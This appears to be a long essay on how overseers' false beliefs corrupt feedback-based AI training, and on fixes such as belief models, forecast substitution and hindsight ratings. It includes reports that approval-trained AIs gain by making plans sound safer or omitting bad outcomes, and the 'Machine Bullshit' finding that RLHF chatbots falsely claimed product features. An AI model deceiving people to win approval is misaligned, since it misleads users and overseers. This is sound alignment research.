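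| Clip | True strengths | Believed, scratch visible | Rating | Believed, scratch hidden | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 10 | 1, 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 6 | 1, 0 | 10 |

When the scratch is visible, the developer can recover both values. Clip 1 shows that a grasp is worth 10. The overseer believed clip 2 was a grasp with a scratch and rated it 6, so a scratch is worth 6 − 10 = −4. In clip 2 the hand actually scratched the table without a grasp, so the clip's true value is −4. A developer who ignored the overseer's false belief would attribute the rating of 6 to the scratch and train the hand to damage tables.

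When the camera hides the scratch, the overseer believes the same thing about both clips and rates both 10. A grasp is still worth 10, but a scratch could be worth −4, 0 or 1,000 without changing either rating. The developer needs at least one clip in which the overseer notices a scratch, so more clips from the same camera would not help. If the overseer rates a visible scratch without a grasp at −4, that completes the model, and the developer can correct the rating of clip 2 even though the overseer never learns what happened in it.

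Lang and Forré give a similar example with four features of computer code. The evaluator overlooks a security vulnerability in one program and sees none in the others, so the ratings are compatible with a value function that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding a program whose vulnerability the evaluator does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misjudges the first program. More generally, when nothing else is known about an overseer's values, the overseer must notice each kind of possible flaw at least some of the time. This fix doesn't work for flaws that nobody ever notices, which may be the most worrying ones in a very capable AI.

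Prior knowledge about values can replace some of the ratings. In another example from the paper, a child called Alice rates four stories, which is enough to work out how much she values rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Three ratings are enough if the developer already knows that her values for scariness and moral lessons are exact opposites. But this is an assumption about the overseer's values, so a mistake in it would distort the values inferred from the ratings.

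The developer does not always need a separate value for each feature. The combined value of 6 would be enough if every possible grasp scratched the table and the hand never scratched it otherwise.

### Using a rougher model

Nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model can replace the true one. They say a substitute covers the true model if, for every set of values in the true model, the substitute has a set of values that gives each behaviour the same true worth and the same rating. If the substitute is also complete, any values in it that fit the ratings will give the correct worth of every behaviour.

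A covering model may need more data. Suppose the developer of the robot hand lists three features: a grasp without a scratch, a grasp with a scratch, and a scratch without a grasp. The overseer's values correspond to 10, 6 and −4 on this list, so the model covers the true one. With the scratch visible, clip 1 fixes the first value at 10, and clip 2 fixes the second at 6 because the overseer thought it showed a grasp with a scratch. Clip 2 really showed a scratch without a grasp, but neither rating fixes that third value. The developer needs another clip or a further assumption, such as that a grasp with a scratch is worth the sum of its parts. Under that assumption, the third value is again 6 − 10 = −4.

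In the paper's example, a hand should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The overseer sees the grid only from below and doesn't care how the scene is oriented. A model that treats mirror-image positions as different still covers the overseer's model. But it is complete only if the developer requires mirror-image positions to have equal values, since some of them look the same from below.

A substitute covers the true model if a fixed linear formula turns the substitute's features into the overseer's, for both true and believed strengths. In the three-feature example, adding the first two strengths gives the strength of the grasp, and adding the last two gives the strength of the scratch. The developer needs to know that such a formula exists, but not what it is.

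### A proposal to use foundation models

Lang and Forré suggest that foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models, could provide the features. Such a model turns its input into a long list of internal numbers. Earlier research has found that many human concepts correspond to linear combinations of these numbers, and tools called sparse autoencoders convert the numbers into features people can interpret. This makes it plausible that a suitable formula exists, at least for a very capable model.

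The proposal needs two versions of the foundation model, one to represent what really happened and one to represent what the overseer understood. The developer gives the second version the clips that the overseer rated, and fits a weight to each of its internal numbers so that the weighted sum predicts the ratings. These weights stand in for the overseer's values. The developer then gives the first version the full record of the AI's behaviour and applies the same weights to its internal numbers. The new weighted sum estimates the behaviour's true worth and can serve as the reward in training.

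Building a version that shares the overseer's misunderstandings is the part that Lang and Forré call most speculative. They offer three options:

- If information is simply missing from the clip, the developer can use the same model twice and let it read only the clip when fitting the weights. This works only if the model cannot infer more from the clip than the overseer can.
- The developer can add a prompt such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", or train the model further to the same end. The model's answers might then resemble a person's while its internal numbers still reflect the truth. Researchers have sometimes been able to predict from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false.
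- The developer can use a copy of the model from earlier in its training, when it was less capable. It might have the same blind spots as a person, but weakness alone does not ensure this.

The paper contains no experiments. Its guarantees require a model that covers the true one exactly, and it leaves approximate versions to future work. If overseers choose between clips instead of giving exact ratings, the developer can learn the ratings only up to a constant, which may no longer cancel out when the weights are applied to the full record. Lang and Forré suggest testing the method on simulated people whose features and beliefs are known, so researchers can compare the inferred values with the true ones.

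### Learning beliefs from behaviour

An older approach infers people's mistaken beliefs from what they do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who misunderstand how their actions affect the world. For example, people often underestimate inertia, so someone steering an object may overshoot a target they want to reach. An observer who assumes that this person understands the physics will misjudge their goal.

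The method starts with tasks whose goals the observer knows. It assumes that people usually choose actions that would work well if their beliefs were true. The score of an action is:

score = Σ p(next state) × (reward + γ × value of next state), summed over the possible next states

Here p is the probability the person assigns to each next state, γ is the discount factor, and the exponential formula turns the scores into choice probabilities. Since the rewards are known, the observer can search for the beliefs that make the observed actions most probable. The observer then uses these beliefs to infer what the person wants in other tasks.

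Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simulated user who moved around a seven-by-seven grid with the wrong idea of what each button did. An algorithm that assumed the user's beliefs were correct failed to learn the user's rewards, but the same algorithm learned them accurately when it used the inferred beliefs. A method that tried to learn rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof in support.

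Even when the rewards are known, more than one set of beliefs can fit a person's actions. If the observer sees only one task, the actions could be explained by a belief that every button leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different targets. They also tried restricting the inferred beliefs to outcomes that some available action could actually produce, which helped in some cases but not all.

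They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' actions fitted a slower version of the game better than the real one. A program used this slower version to work out where each player was trying to go, then chose the action that would get them there in the real game. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

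This is good evidence that the inferred model helped, but weaker evidence that it described the players' beliefs. A player with slow reactions might also act as if the game were slower than it is, even if they understood its speed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to compute. Whether the model describes real beliefs hardly matters when the goal is to help someone land a spacecraft, but it matters more when a developer wants to say that an overseer's approval rested on a false belief.

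A developer could adapt the method to approval judgments by asking overseers which of several plans would best achieve a goal the developer has set. Their answers would reveal their beliefs about consequences, and the developer could use those beliefs to interpret their approval of plans with other goals. Like the original method, this assumes that the same beliefs carry over between tasks.

### Beliefs about what the agent will do next

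Raters often judge an AI's work before it is finished. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* argued in 2026 that they do so by comparing the futures they imagine. If so, their ratings of partial work contain predictions. An earlier regret-based model by Knox and colleagues allows for these predictions. It scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, assuming that the agent acts perfectly afterwards.

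The belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues keeps the exponential formula but scores each action by its advantage, meaning how much better the rater expects it to turn out than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. Their example has a safe move worth 0 and a risky one that may win or lose. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and both clips end after the first move, before any reward arrives. The table shows the probability that a rater prefers the risky clip, with no discounting and a scale factor of 1.

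| Model of the rater | Expected result of the risky move | Probability of preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only rewards inside the clip | 0 | 50% |
| Assumes perfect play afterwards | 1 | 73% |
| Believes the agent wins 90% of the time | 0.8 | 69% |
| Believes the agent wins 30% of the time | −0.4 | 40% |

A developer who misjudges the rater's belief can get their values backwards. Suppose the rater values a win by the agent at 1 and a loss at −1, but gives it only a 30% chance of winning. The risky clip is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to them, and they prefer it 40% of the time. Now suppose the developer thinks the rater expects a win 90% of the time. If v is the value of winning and −v the value of losing, the developer solves 0.9v − 0.1v = −0.4 and gets v = −0.5, wrongly concluding that the rater wants the agent to lose.

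Dandekar and colleagues also ask what raters should believe. They define the ideal belief as one that leads raters to give the preferences that train the best possible agent from the available clips. Their warning against assuming perfection does not apply when preferences are unlimited and error-free and the agent is capable of perfect behaviour.

Their main theorem gives an upper limit on the damage from a wrong belief. If the rater's estimate of one action in one situation differs from the ideal by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This limit is about 3.3δ at γ = 0.7 and 100δ at γ = 0.99. If there are several errors, the largest sets the limit. A sharper version weights each error by how often the agent reaches that situation, so mistakes about rare situations matter less. The theorem assumes error-free comparisons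 of single steps and an agent that can learn a separate action for each situation. It therefore does not cover neural networks, where learning about one situation affects behaviour in others. The proof also requires the ideal belief to match how well the trained agent would actually do.

To test the effect with a limited agent, Dandekar and colleagues simulated a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent moved at random on a fixed share of its steps, and the simulated rater's belief about that share could be right or wrong. The researchers then trained the agent on the rater's preferences over 100 random paths. The table shows the average total reward they report, with correct beliefs along the diagonal.

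| Share of random moves the rater assumes | Agent: 0% | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The matching belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. The agent that made 10% random moves did better when the rater assumed none (3.11 against 1.47). A belief closer to the truth was not always better. For the agent with 50% random moves, assuming 10% produced a worse result than assuming none. When the agent made no random moves, wrongly assuming some cut its reward from 7.92 to 3.49 or less. The experiment supports the claim that raters should not always assume perfection, but it does not show that every improvement in accuracy helps.

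In the priming study mentioned earlier, participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one video in each pair showed the car saving time with a manoeuvre, such as overtaking a slow vehicle, that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 in each group.

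Participants who had seen the bad driving chose the cautious video more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means complete separation. Neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so it is weaker evidence about raters who were unsure.

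The researchers interpret this as an effect of beliefs. To support this, they asked participants what skills the car still needed to learn, and the language model GPT-4 scored the answers of those who had seen the crash as less positive about the car's safety. But watching a crash could also make crashes seem worse, which would change participants' values instead of, or as well as, their beliefs. The study did not measure the two separately. A developer who treated the whole shift as a change in belief might therefore remove a real change in how much participants disliked danger.

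Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the agent's known limitations, or showing them recordings of its current behaviour at intervals during training. They do not try to reinterpret ratings afterwards, so they avoid having to guess what the raters believed. The recordings should be representative, because a selection that hid the agent's failures would manipulate the raters. Even representative recordings of accidents might affect how much raters dislike accidents.

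### When the belief model is wrong

A developer who models an overseer's beliefs can also misread a real preference as a mistake. Suppose the ball is fragile, and the overseer correctly sees that the hand has stopped in front of it. They want the hand to stop there, so they rate the clip 6. If the developer assumes that the overseer mistook this for a grasp, the developer will credit the 6 to grasping and train the hand to close on the ball. Ordinary RLHF would have rewarded the hand for stopping, as the overseer wanted.

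Further ratings can sometimes expose the error. If the overseer sees an unmistakable grasp and rates it −2, no single value for grasping fits both ratings. The developer then knows that something is wrong with the believed strengths, the list of features or the assumption that values add up. But a developer who can assume a different misunderstanding for each clip can always make the ratings fit, for instance by supposing that the overseer misread the second clip too. The ratings can test a belief model only if something else limits which beliefs the developer may attribute to the overseer.

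Small errors in a belief model or a rating can also cause large errors in the inferred values. In the scratched-table example, suppose the overseer barely notices the scratch, so that its believed strength in clip 2 is 0.1. Their rating is 10 + 0.1 × (−4) = 9.6, and dividing the difference of −0.4 by 0.1 gives the correct value of −4. If the developer puts the believed strength at 0.02, the inferred value is −20. If the overseer rounds the rating to 10, the inferred value is 0. The belief model is complete in all these cases, but the ratings contain so little information about the scratch that the inferred value is unreliable.

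Modelling an overseer as a typical evaluator is especially risky when the overseer notices more than most. Suppose a security expert gives a simple program a 2 because it contains a vulnerability, and gives a more complicated but safe program an 8. If the belief model assumes that evaluators miss such vulnerabilities, simplicity may be the only difference left to explain the ratings. The developer would then conclude that the expert dislikes simple code, and would miss the warning about the vulnerability.

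A developer can check some of these cases by asking overseers what they thought they saw. An overseer who says the ball was in the hand probably misread the clip, while one who says the hand stopped short probably meant to reward stopping short. Asking about every feature of every clip would be slow, but asking about a random sample would show how often the belief model wrongly attributes a mistake to an overseer.

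## What happens when better predictions replace the overseer's own?

A developer using a belief model keeps the overseer's rating but interprets it differently. Belief substitution instead replaces the rating with a new one that combines the overseer's values with someone else's forecast. The developer doesn't have to find out whether the overseer thought the hand was holding the ball, but does need a value for each outcome and a forecaster more reliable than the overseer.

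### The procedure

The calculation takes four steps:

1. List the outcomes that each action might have.
2. Ask the overseer how good or bad each outcome would be, supposing that it happened.
3. Get the probability of each outcome from a better forecaster, such as an expert, a statistical model or a betting market.
4. Multiply each probability by the overseer's value for that outcome, and add up the results for each action.

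In the running example, replacing the overseer's estimate of 5% with a forecast of 30% lowers plan A's score from 8.5 to 1, so plan B, which scores 6, now ranks higher. The overseer contributes only the values, and the developer has to ask for these directly because many combinations of beliefs and values would produce the same ratings. The score leaves out anything the overseer cares about besides outcomes.

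Replacing an overseer's predictions while keeping their values appeals to people who think that the overseer is the final authority on what they want but not on what will happen. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) rely on the same distinction when they discuss trade in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. People commonly accept trades that arise from different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, but when two people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken.

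### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing whole countries this way. In the system he describes in *Futarchy*, elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement. Betting markets would estimate each proposed policy's effect on it, and a policy would become law if those estimates clearly showed that it would raise expected welfare. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy combines values tolerably but information badly, so he wants to replace only the part that handles information.

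The market can produce the estimates through bets that are called off if a condition isn't met. For plan A, a trader could sell a ticket that pays $1 if the side effect occurs, and refund the buyer if nobody carries out the plan. A price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance of the side effect given plan A. For a national policy, the payment would depend on measured welfare, and the price conditional on adopting the policy would be compared with the price conditional on rejecting it.

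Hanson argues for markets because they pay people to correct errors. Traders who know little either stay out or lose money until they leave. He cites racetrack odds that improved on the experts' predictions, orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts, election markets that beat opinion polls, and markets at Hewlett Packard that beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. He concedes that markets misprice long shots when trading is expensive, and that long-term prices may swing too much. His examples also concern events whose outcomes are soon known and hard to dispute, so they are weaker evidence about a plan whose consequences are slow or disputed.

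He doesn't want to put the experts in charge instead, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A similar concern applies to an AI that forecasts the results of its own plans. The shopping chatbot in an earlier example supplied the predictions its customers based their ratings on, so replacing their forecasts with its own would have changed nothing.

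Conditional prices can also be misread. Suppose people carry out plan A only after an inspection shows that the surroundings are sturdy. The ticket might then cost 5 cents, even though the plan would have a 30% risk without the inspection. The price is correct for the cases where people go ahead, but an overseer would be wrong to skip the inspection because the price was low. Belief substitution requires the probability of an outcome if someone takes the action, which may differ from how often the outcome happens when people choose to take it.

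Futarchy also needs a measure of welfare that people can check afterwards, since otherwise nobody could settle the bets. Hanson suggests starting with gross domestic product and adding happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. He thinks this is feasible because it isn't very hard to tell rich, satisfied nations from poor, miserable ones. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) discusses thirty-three design issues and describes a more specific design that responds to them. If the measure leaves out something voters care about, however, more accurate bets cannot correct the omission.

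### What the overseer knows and the forecaster doesn't

A forecaster can be more accurate than the overseer in general and still lack a fact the overseer has. Suppose both start with a 20% estimate that the surroundings are fragile, and that plan A has its side effect if they are. The forecaster studies failure records and raises its estimate to 30%. The overseer hasn't seen the records but has watched a technician service the equipment, and lowers their estimate to 5%.

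If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the surroundings are fragile, Bayes' rule combines them by multiplying odds. The starting odds are 1 to 4. The service visit multiplies them by 4/19 and the records multiply them by 12/7, which gives 12 to 133, or a chance of about 8%. Plan A then scores about 7.5 and beats plan B. Using the forecaster's 30% instead would give plan A a score of 1 and lead to the wrong choice, even though the forecaster made no mistake. The developer should therefore pass the overseer's evidence to the forecaster before replacing the overseer's estimate.

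Abram Demski objects to replacing a person's beliefs with the AI's, even when the AI knows the person's utility function perfectly. In *Policy Alignment*, he imagines a plan that the AI expects to have many good consequences and that people expect to have many bad ones, with no time to find out who is right. An AI that combines human values with its own beliefs carries out the plan. Demski would prefer an AI that does what the humans would want it to do, judged by their own probabilities as well as their own utilities. This AI still needs its own beliefs to estimate what the humans believe and want. It doesn't have to separate their beliefs from their values, since every pair of probabilities and utilities that fits their preferences recommends the same action.

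A reader replied that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner, unaware that it knows them, would object. Demski answered that this depends on what the owner thinks of the AI's beliefs about lotteries. An owner who considers them well calibrated, meaning that the AI is right about as often as its confidence implies, will favour a policy of buying whenever the AI is sure, but one who considers them unreliable has no reason to want the ticket.

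The running example shows how much substitution depends on trust in the forecaster. The overseer believes the risk is 5% and then hears a forecast of 30%. If they think such a forecast is twice as likely when the surroundings are fragile as when they are sturdy, their odds rise from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, a risk of about 9.5%, and they still prefer plan A. They switch to plan B if they think the forecast is at least about three times as likely in fragile surroundings. An overseer who trusts the forecaster completely would adopt the 30% anyway, so substitution gives the same result as their own updating.

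The disagreement is therefore about overseers who distrust the forecaster. Demski's rule protects those who have good reason to, but it leaves the others' factual errors uncorrected. A developer can reduce unwarranted distrust by showing overseers how often the forecaster's past predictions came true. That helps less with a new kind of plan, for which there is no record of past predictions.

Wei Dai raised a more radical doubt in a comment on the essay, *What about calling it "policy alignment" in analogy with "value alignment"?* If a probability expresses how much a person cares about each possible world, he might want an AI to use his own probabilities. A developer who replaced them would then be changing some of his values. Few people would call their estimate of an accident risk a value, but the idea is more plausible for questions that no evidence could settle.

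### When two errors cancel

Better predictions can lead to a worse decision if the overseer's values also contain an error. Suppose a new plan is worth 10 if it succeeds, and the alternative is worth 6. The overseer puts the chance of a side effect at 20% when it is really 5%. They value the side effect at −20, but on reflection would value it at −80. The table shows the plan's score under each combination of probability and value.

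| Chance of side effect | Valued at −20 | Valued at −80 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the overseer's estimate) | 4 | −8 |
| 5% (the true figure) | 8.5 | 5.5 |

The overseer scores the plan 4 and chooses the alternative. Correcting both the probability and the harm raises the plan's score to 5.5, so the alternative is still the better choice. Correcting only the probability raises the score to 8.5, which wrongly puts the plan ahead. This happens because the overseer overestimated the probability and underestimated the harm, and the two errors had nearly cancelled.

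With the side effect valued at −20, the plan scores 10 − 30s, where s is the estimated chance of the side effect. The fully corrected score is 5.5, which this formula gives when s is 15%. Any estimate between 5% and 25% therefore gives a more accurate score than the true chance does, as long as the error in the values remains.

An overseer's factual errors and value errors can cancel because of how the overseer learned. Overseers who learn from experience see whether the plans they approved went well, which tests their verdicts but not the probabilities and utilities behind them. Someone who tends to understate how bad harms are may learn to exaggerate how likely they are, until their decisions come out about right. If a developer then supplied accurate probabilities, this overseer would still understate the harms and so would tend to approve plans that are too risky.

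Substitution reduces the average squared error of the scores over many judgments if the overseer's probability estimates are right on average and the errors in them are unrelated to the errors in the overseer's values. This is because it removes one source of error and leaves the other unchanged. Individual scores can still get worse, as in the table.

A developer can look for cancelling errors by asking the overseer how much risk they would accept. Someone who values the side effect at −20 should prefer the plan to the alternative at any risk below about 13%, while someone who values it at −80 should prefer it only below about 4.4%. If an overseer says −20 but would refuse a 10% risk, their stated values don't match their preferences, and the developer should resolve the mismatch before inserting a forecast. The check is most useful when substituting the forecast would reverse the overseer's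 verdict.

### Translating the forecast into the overseer's terms

The calculation makes sense only if the forecast covers the same outcomes that the overseer valued. Suppose a forecaster gives plan A a 5% chance of breaking the equipment, a 25% chance of putting it slightly out of calibration, and a 70% chance of doing neither. The overseer assigned −20 to "damaging the equipment" and never thought about calibration. If lost calibration counts as damage, the chance of damage is 30% and plan A scores 1. If it counts as success, the chance of damage is 5% and plan A scores 8.5. Plan B scores 6, so the same forecast and values favor plan B in the first case and plan A in the second.

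The overseer could settle this by giving lost calibration its own value. If that value is v, plan A scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.25 × v + 0.05 × (−20) = 6 + 0.25v, so it beats plan B whenever v is above zero. But this requires a new value judgment, and a detailed forecast could require thousands of them.

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why the difficulty is general. Wentworth represents a person as an ideal Bayesian whose utility depends on latent variables, which the person infers but doesn't directly observe. Examples include trees, cars and the happiness of strangers. These variables belong to the person's own model of the world, yet the person wants strangers to be happy in reality, not just to look happy. A forecaster with a different model must therefore work out what in that model, if anything, corresponds to each thing the person values.

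If an AI replaces a person's model of the world with a better one, the person's utility function may have nothing to apply to. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if there are no ghosts. The AI could drop ghosts from the calculation, but the person might have preferred to transfer their concern to something else, such as the memory of the dead. Keeping the person's model would avoid this problem, but the AI's predictions might then be wrong.

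Ordinary outcomes are usually easier to translate between models. Wentworth notes that even an alien with a very different model could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because studying one tree reveals something about the others. Broken equipment is presumably no harder to recognise, and replacing the overseer's predictions is safest for outcomes like these. For difficult cases, where something people value turns out not to be real, Demski suggests in a comment on *The Pointers Problem* that an AI should learn how people think such discoveries ought to be handled. People have often made these discoveries, and they have views about good and bad ways to respond.

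Broad outcomes cause a different problem, because the values people give them already contain predictions. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) defines an outcome as a set of possible worlds. The outcome in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, includes every possible world where it is there. The side effect of plan A similarly covers many possible accidents. The overseer might give −10 to an accident that only damages equipment and −110 to one that also injures someone. If they think one accident in ten causes an injury, the value they report for the side effect is the average, 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−110) = −20.

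If half of such accidents actually cause injuries, the same values give an average of −60. A perfect forecast of whether an accident will happen doesn't correct this, because the −20 already includes the mistaken belief about how often accidents cause injuries. The developer can correct it by listing accidents with and without injuries separately and getting a forecast for each. The error of −20 instead of −80 in the previous example could also have been a factual mistake that looked like a mistake about values.

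Broad outcomes hide the overseer's factual errors, but a finer list gives the overseer more outcomes to evaluate and leaves the developer to guess more of the values. In an earlier abstract of the same work, de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem: people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI must predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. A developer who fills in missing values this way is relying on a second forecast, of what the overseer would say.

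### Choosing which outcomes to describe

The person or system that writes the list of outcomes can determine which plan wins without stating anything false. Suppose the list for plan A contains only "equipment broken" and "equipment not broken". The overseer gives the second a 10, and plan A scores 8.5. If the list includes lost calibration as a separate outcome, the overseer might give it −4. Plan A would then score 5 and lose to plan B, even though the probabilities are correct in both versions.

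In a more disturbing example from Wentworth, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is happening in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as the others. When the pictures of another world happen to include mass graves, probably from a news report, the person ranks it low. The AI may conclude that the person objects to genocide only when it appears in the news.

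Asking the person to rank actions instead of pictures would avoid this mistake, but they would then have to predict what the actions will do, which substitution was supposed to spare them.

An AI that gains from approval has an incentive to leave out unwelcome outcomes when it describes its own plans. The developer can ask other people, or a separate AI, to add outcomes to the list and split broad ones into parts. If the choice changes when someone adds an item, the overseer needs to consider that item. An ordinary approval judgment also ignores whatever the overseer fails to think of, but it leaves no written list for critics to examine.

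### When overseers agree for opposite reasons

Developers often collect judgments from several people, but unanimous approval isn't necessarily safe to rely on, because people with conflicting values can agree when their beliefs conflict too. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who plan to fight a duel to the death. Each assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 to each of them, so both prefer to fight.

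If r is the chance that the first gentleman wins, the duel is worth 6r − 5 to him and 1 − 6r to his opponent. The first should fight only if r is above 5/6, and the second only if it is below 1/6, so no single forecast could make both want to fight. With a forecast of 50%, the duel is worth −2 to each, so although they had agreed to fight, they would agree not to once this forecast replaced their own.

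In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference but not the reasons for it. In his main example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to a neighbour that is modernising fast. One group considers the country's traditional way of life backward and expects the bridge to bring in enough goods and technology to end it. The other group loves that way of life and expects only a little extra traffic, which will make it more convenient.

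Replacing the two groups' predictions with a better forecast would reveal a conflict between them. If the forecast predicts the flood, the second group will turn against the bridge, and if it predicts a trickle, the first group will lose its reason for wanting one. Even after a developer has put every overseer's judgment on the same factual basis, the overseers may still disagree about values, and the forecast can't determine how much weight each of them should get. Mongin concludes only that the original agreement gives an outside observer no reason either to build the bridge or to reject it.

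Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, if two rational people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many pairs of acts on which they agree spuriously, that is, for opposite reasons. The framework includes many acts that nobody could carry out, so this doesn't establish how often real raters agree spuriously. But it does mean that a developer can't assume raters who reach the same verdict did so for the same reasons.

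Mongin also distinguishes preferring something from deciding it. If citizens unanimously elect a president, the result is legitimate even if they voted for incompatible reasons. Overseers may have similar authority, for instance because they own the equipment that plan A puts at risk. Their joint approval might then settle the matter, and a developer who recalculated that approval without asking them would overrule a decision that was theirs to make. The developer could still give them the better forecast and let them decide again.

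In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a test that doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. An agreement counts only if some shared set of beliefs could justify the preference for everyone. The duel fails this test, but an agreement can pass it and still be unsound. Suppose one overseer would approve plan A at any risk below 13% and another at any risk below 40%. Their agreement passes because a risk of 10% would satisfy both, but if the true risk is 30%, only the second would still approve after seeing a correct forecast.

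### Combining the forecasts

If several people have useful beliefs as well as legitimate values, the developer must combine both. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler recall the decision analyst Howard Raiffa's argument that every expert on a panel can prefer option a to option b even though the average of their probabilities and the average of their utilities together favour b. Raiffa thought b was then the right choice. Gilboa and colleagues support this with a theorem. They require society to be indifferent between two options only when everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the probabilities involved. Given expected-utility preferences, society meets this condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted combination of individual probabilities.

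Averaging probabilities can discard information, however, as Mongin shows with an urn that contains mostly black balls. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose 5% of the balls are white. A person who has drawn a white ball gives "even" a 5% chance, because the other person must also have drawn white for the number to be even. If both people report 5%, the average is also 5%. But the observer can infer from the two reports that both people drew white balls, which makes the number certainly even.

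Mongin and Pivato call this kind of case "complementary ignorance" in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) explain in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that people may agree on a probability only because each lacks what the others know, so the 2004 condition doesn't exclude such cases. They argue that forming collective beliefs is a problem about knowledge, while combining people's welfare is an ethical problem, and that there is no reason for one theorem to solve both. Belief substitution fits this view well, since the developer can choose the best forecasting method without changing how much each overseer's values count.

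The verdict can still depend on the choice of method. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) changes the duel so that the second gentleman doesn't mind dying and may have a superior weapon. The two men's average utility is 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second wins. Both men then learn that the second has no superior weapon. The first now puts his own chance of winning at 94%, while the second puts the first man's chance at 50%.

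The average of these updated beliefs is 72%, which gives the duel a score of −0.19. If the group instead averages the original beliefs and then updates the average on the same news, the chance is 83% and the score is 0.08. The two orders use the same information and values but lead to opposite decisions. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, only a geometric average of beliefs lets a group update consistently. This average multiplies the individual probabilities, each raised to a power that serves as its weight, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Here it gives the duel a score of 0.01 in either order. A developer who relies on several forecasters should therefore choose the rule for combining their forecasts before seeing which plan it favours.

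## Does showing the overseer the outcome first correct the rating?

In belief substitution, the overseer values a list of outcomes in the abstract and someone else does the forecasting. A developer can also wait to ask for a rating until the overseer has seen what happened. An overseer who has watched plan A damage the equipment no longer has to estimate how likely damage was. If waiting would take too long or expose people to harm, the developer can show a simulated outcome instead. Both kinds of rating are hindsight feedback, as opposed to ordinary foresight feedback.

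### Why foresight feedback rewards raised expectations

In the running example, the overseer scores plan A at 10 − 30s, where s is their estimate of the chance of a side effect. If the AI lowers this estimate by one percentage point, the score rises by 0.3, whatever the real risk is. An AI that describes its own plans can therefore earn more approval by finding better plans or by making its plans sound safer, and the second may be easier. Liang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. Making plans sound better than they are does harm because people act on the expectations it raises.

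In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots trained on end-of-conversation ratings made such claims. In each test, a customer wanted a particular feature and could choose between three products. The researchers controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest one, because a cheap product with the right feature would please the customer most. When Llama-3-8B had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

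The researchers also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. RLHF had weakened the link between these probabilities and what the chatbot told customers more than it had made the probabilities themselves less accurate. The problem was therefore mostly in what the chatbot reported, which is what rewarding it for raising customers' expectations would produce. The same group had trained these models for its work on hindsight feedback, so this result examines the original finding more closely but does not independently replicate it.

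### Foresight value and hindsight value

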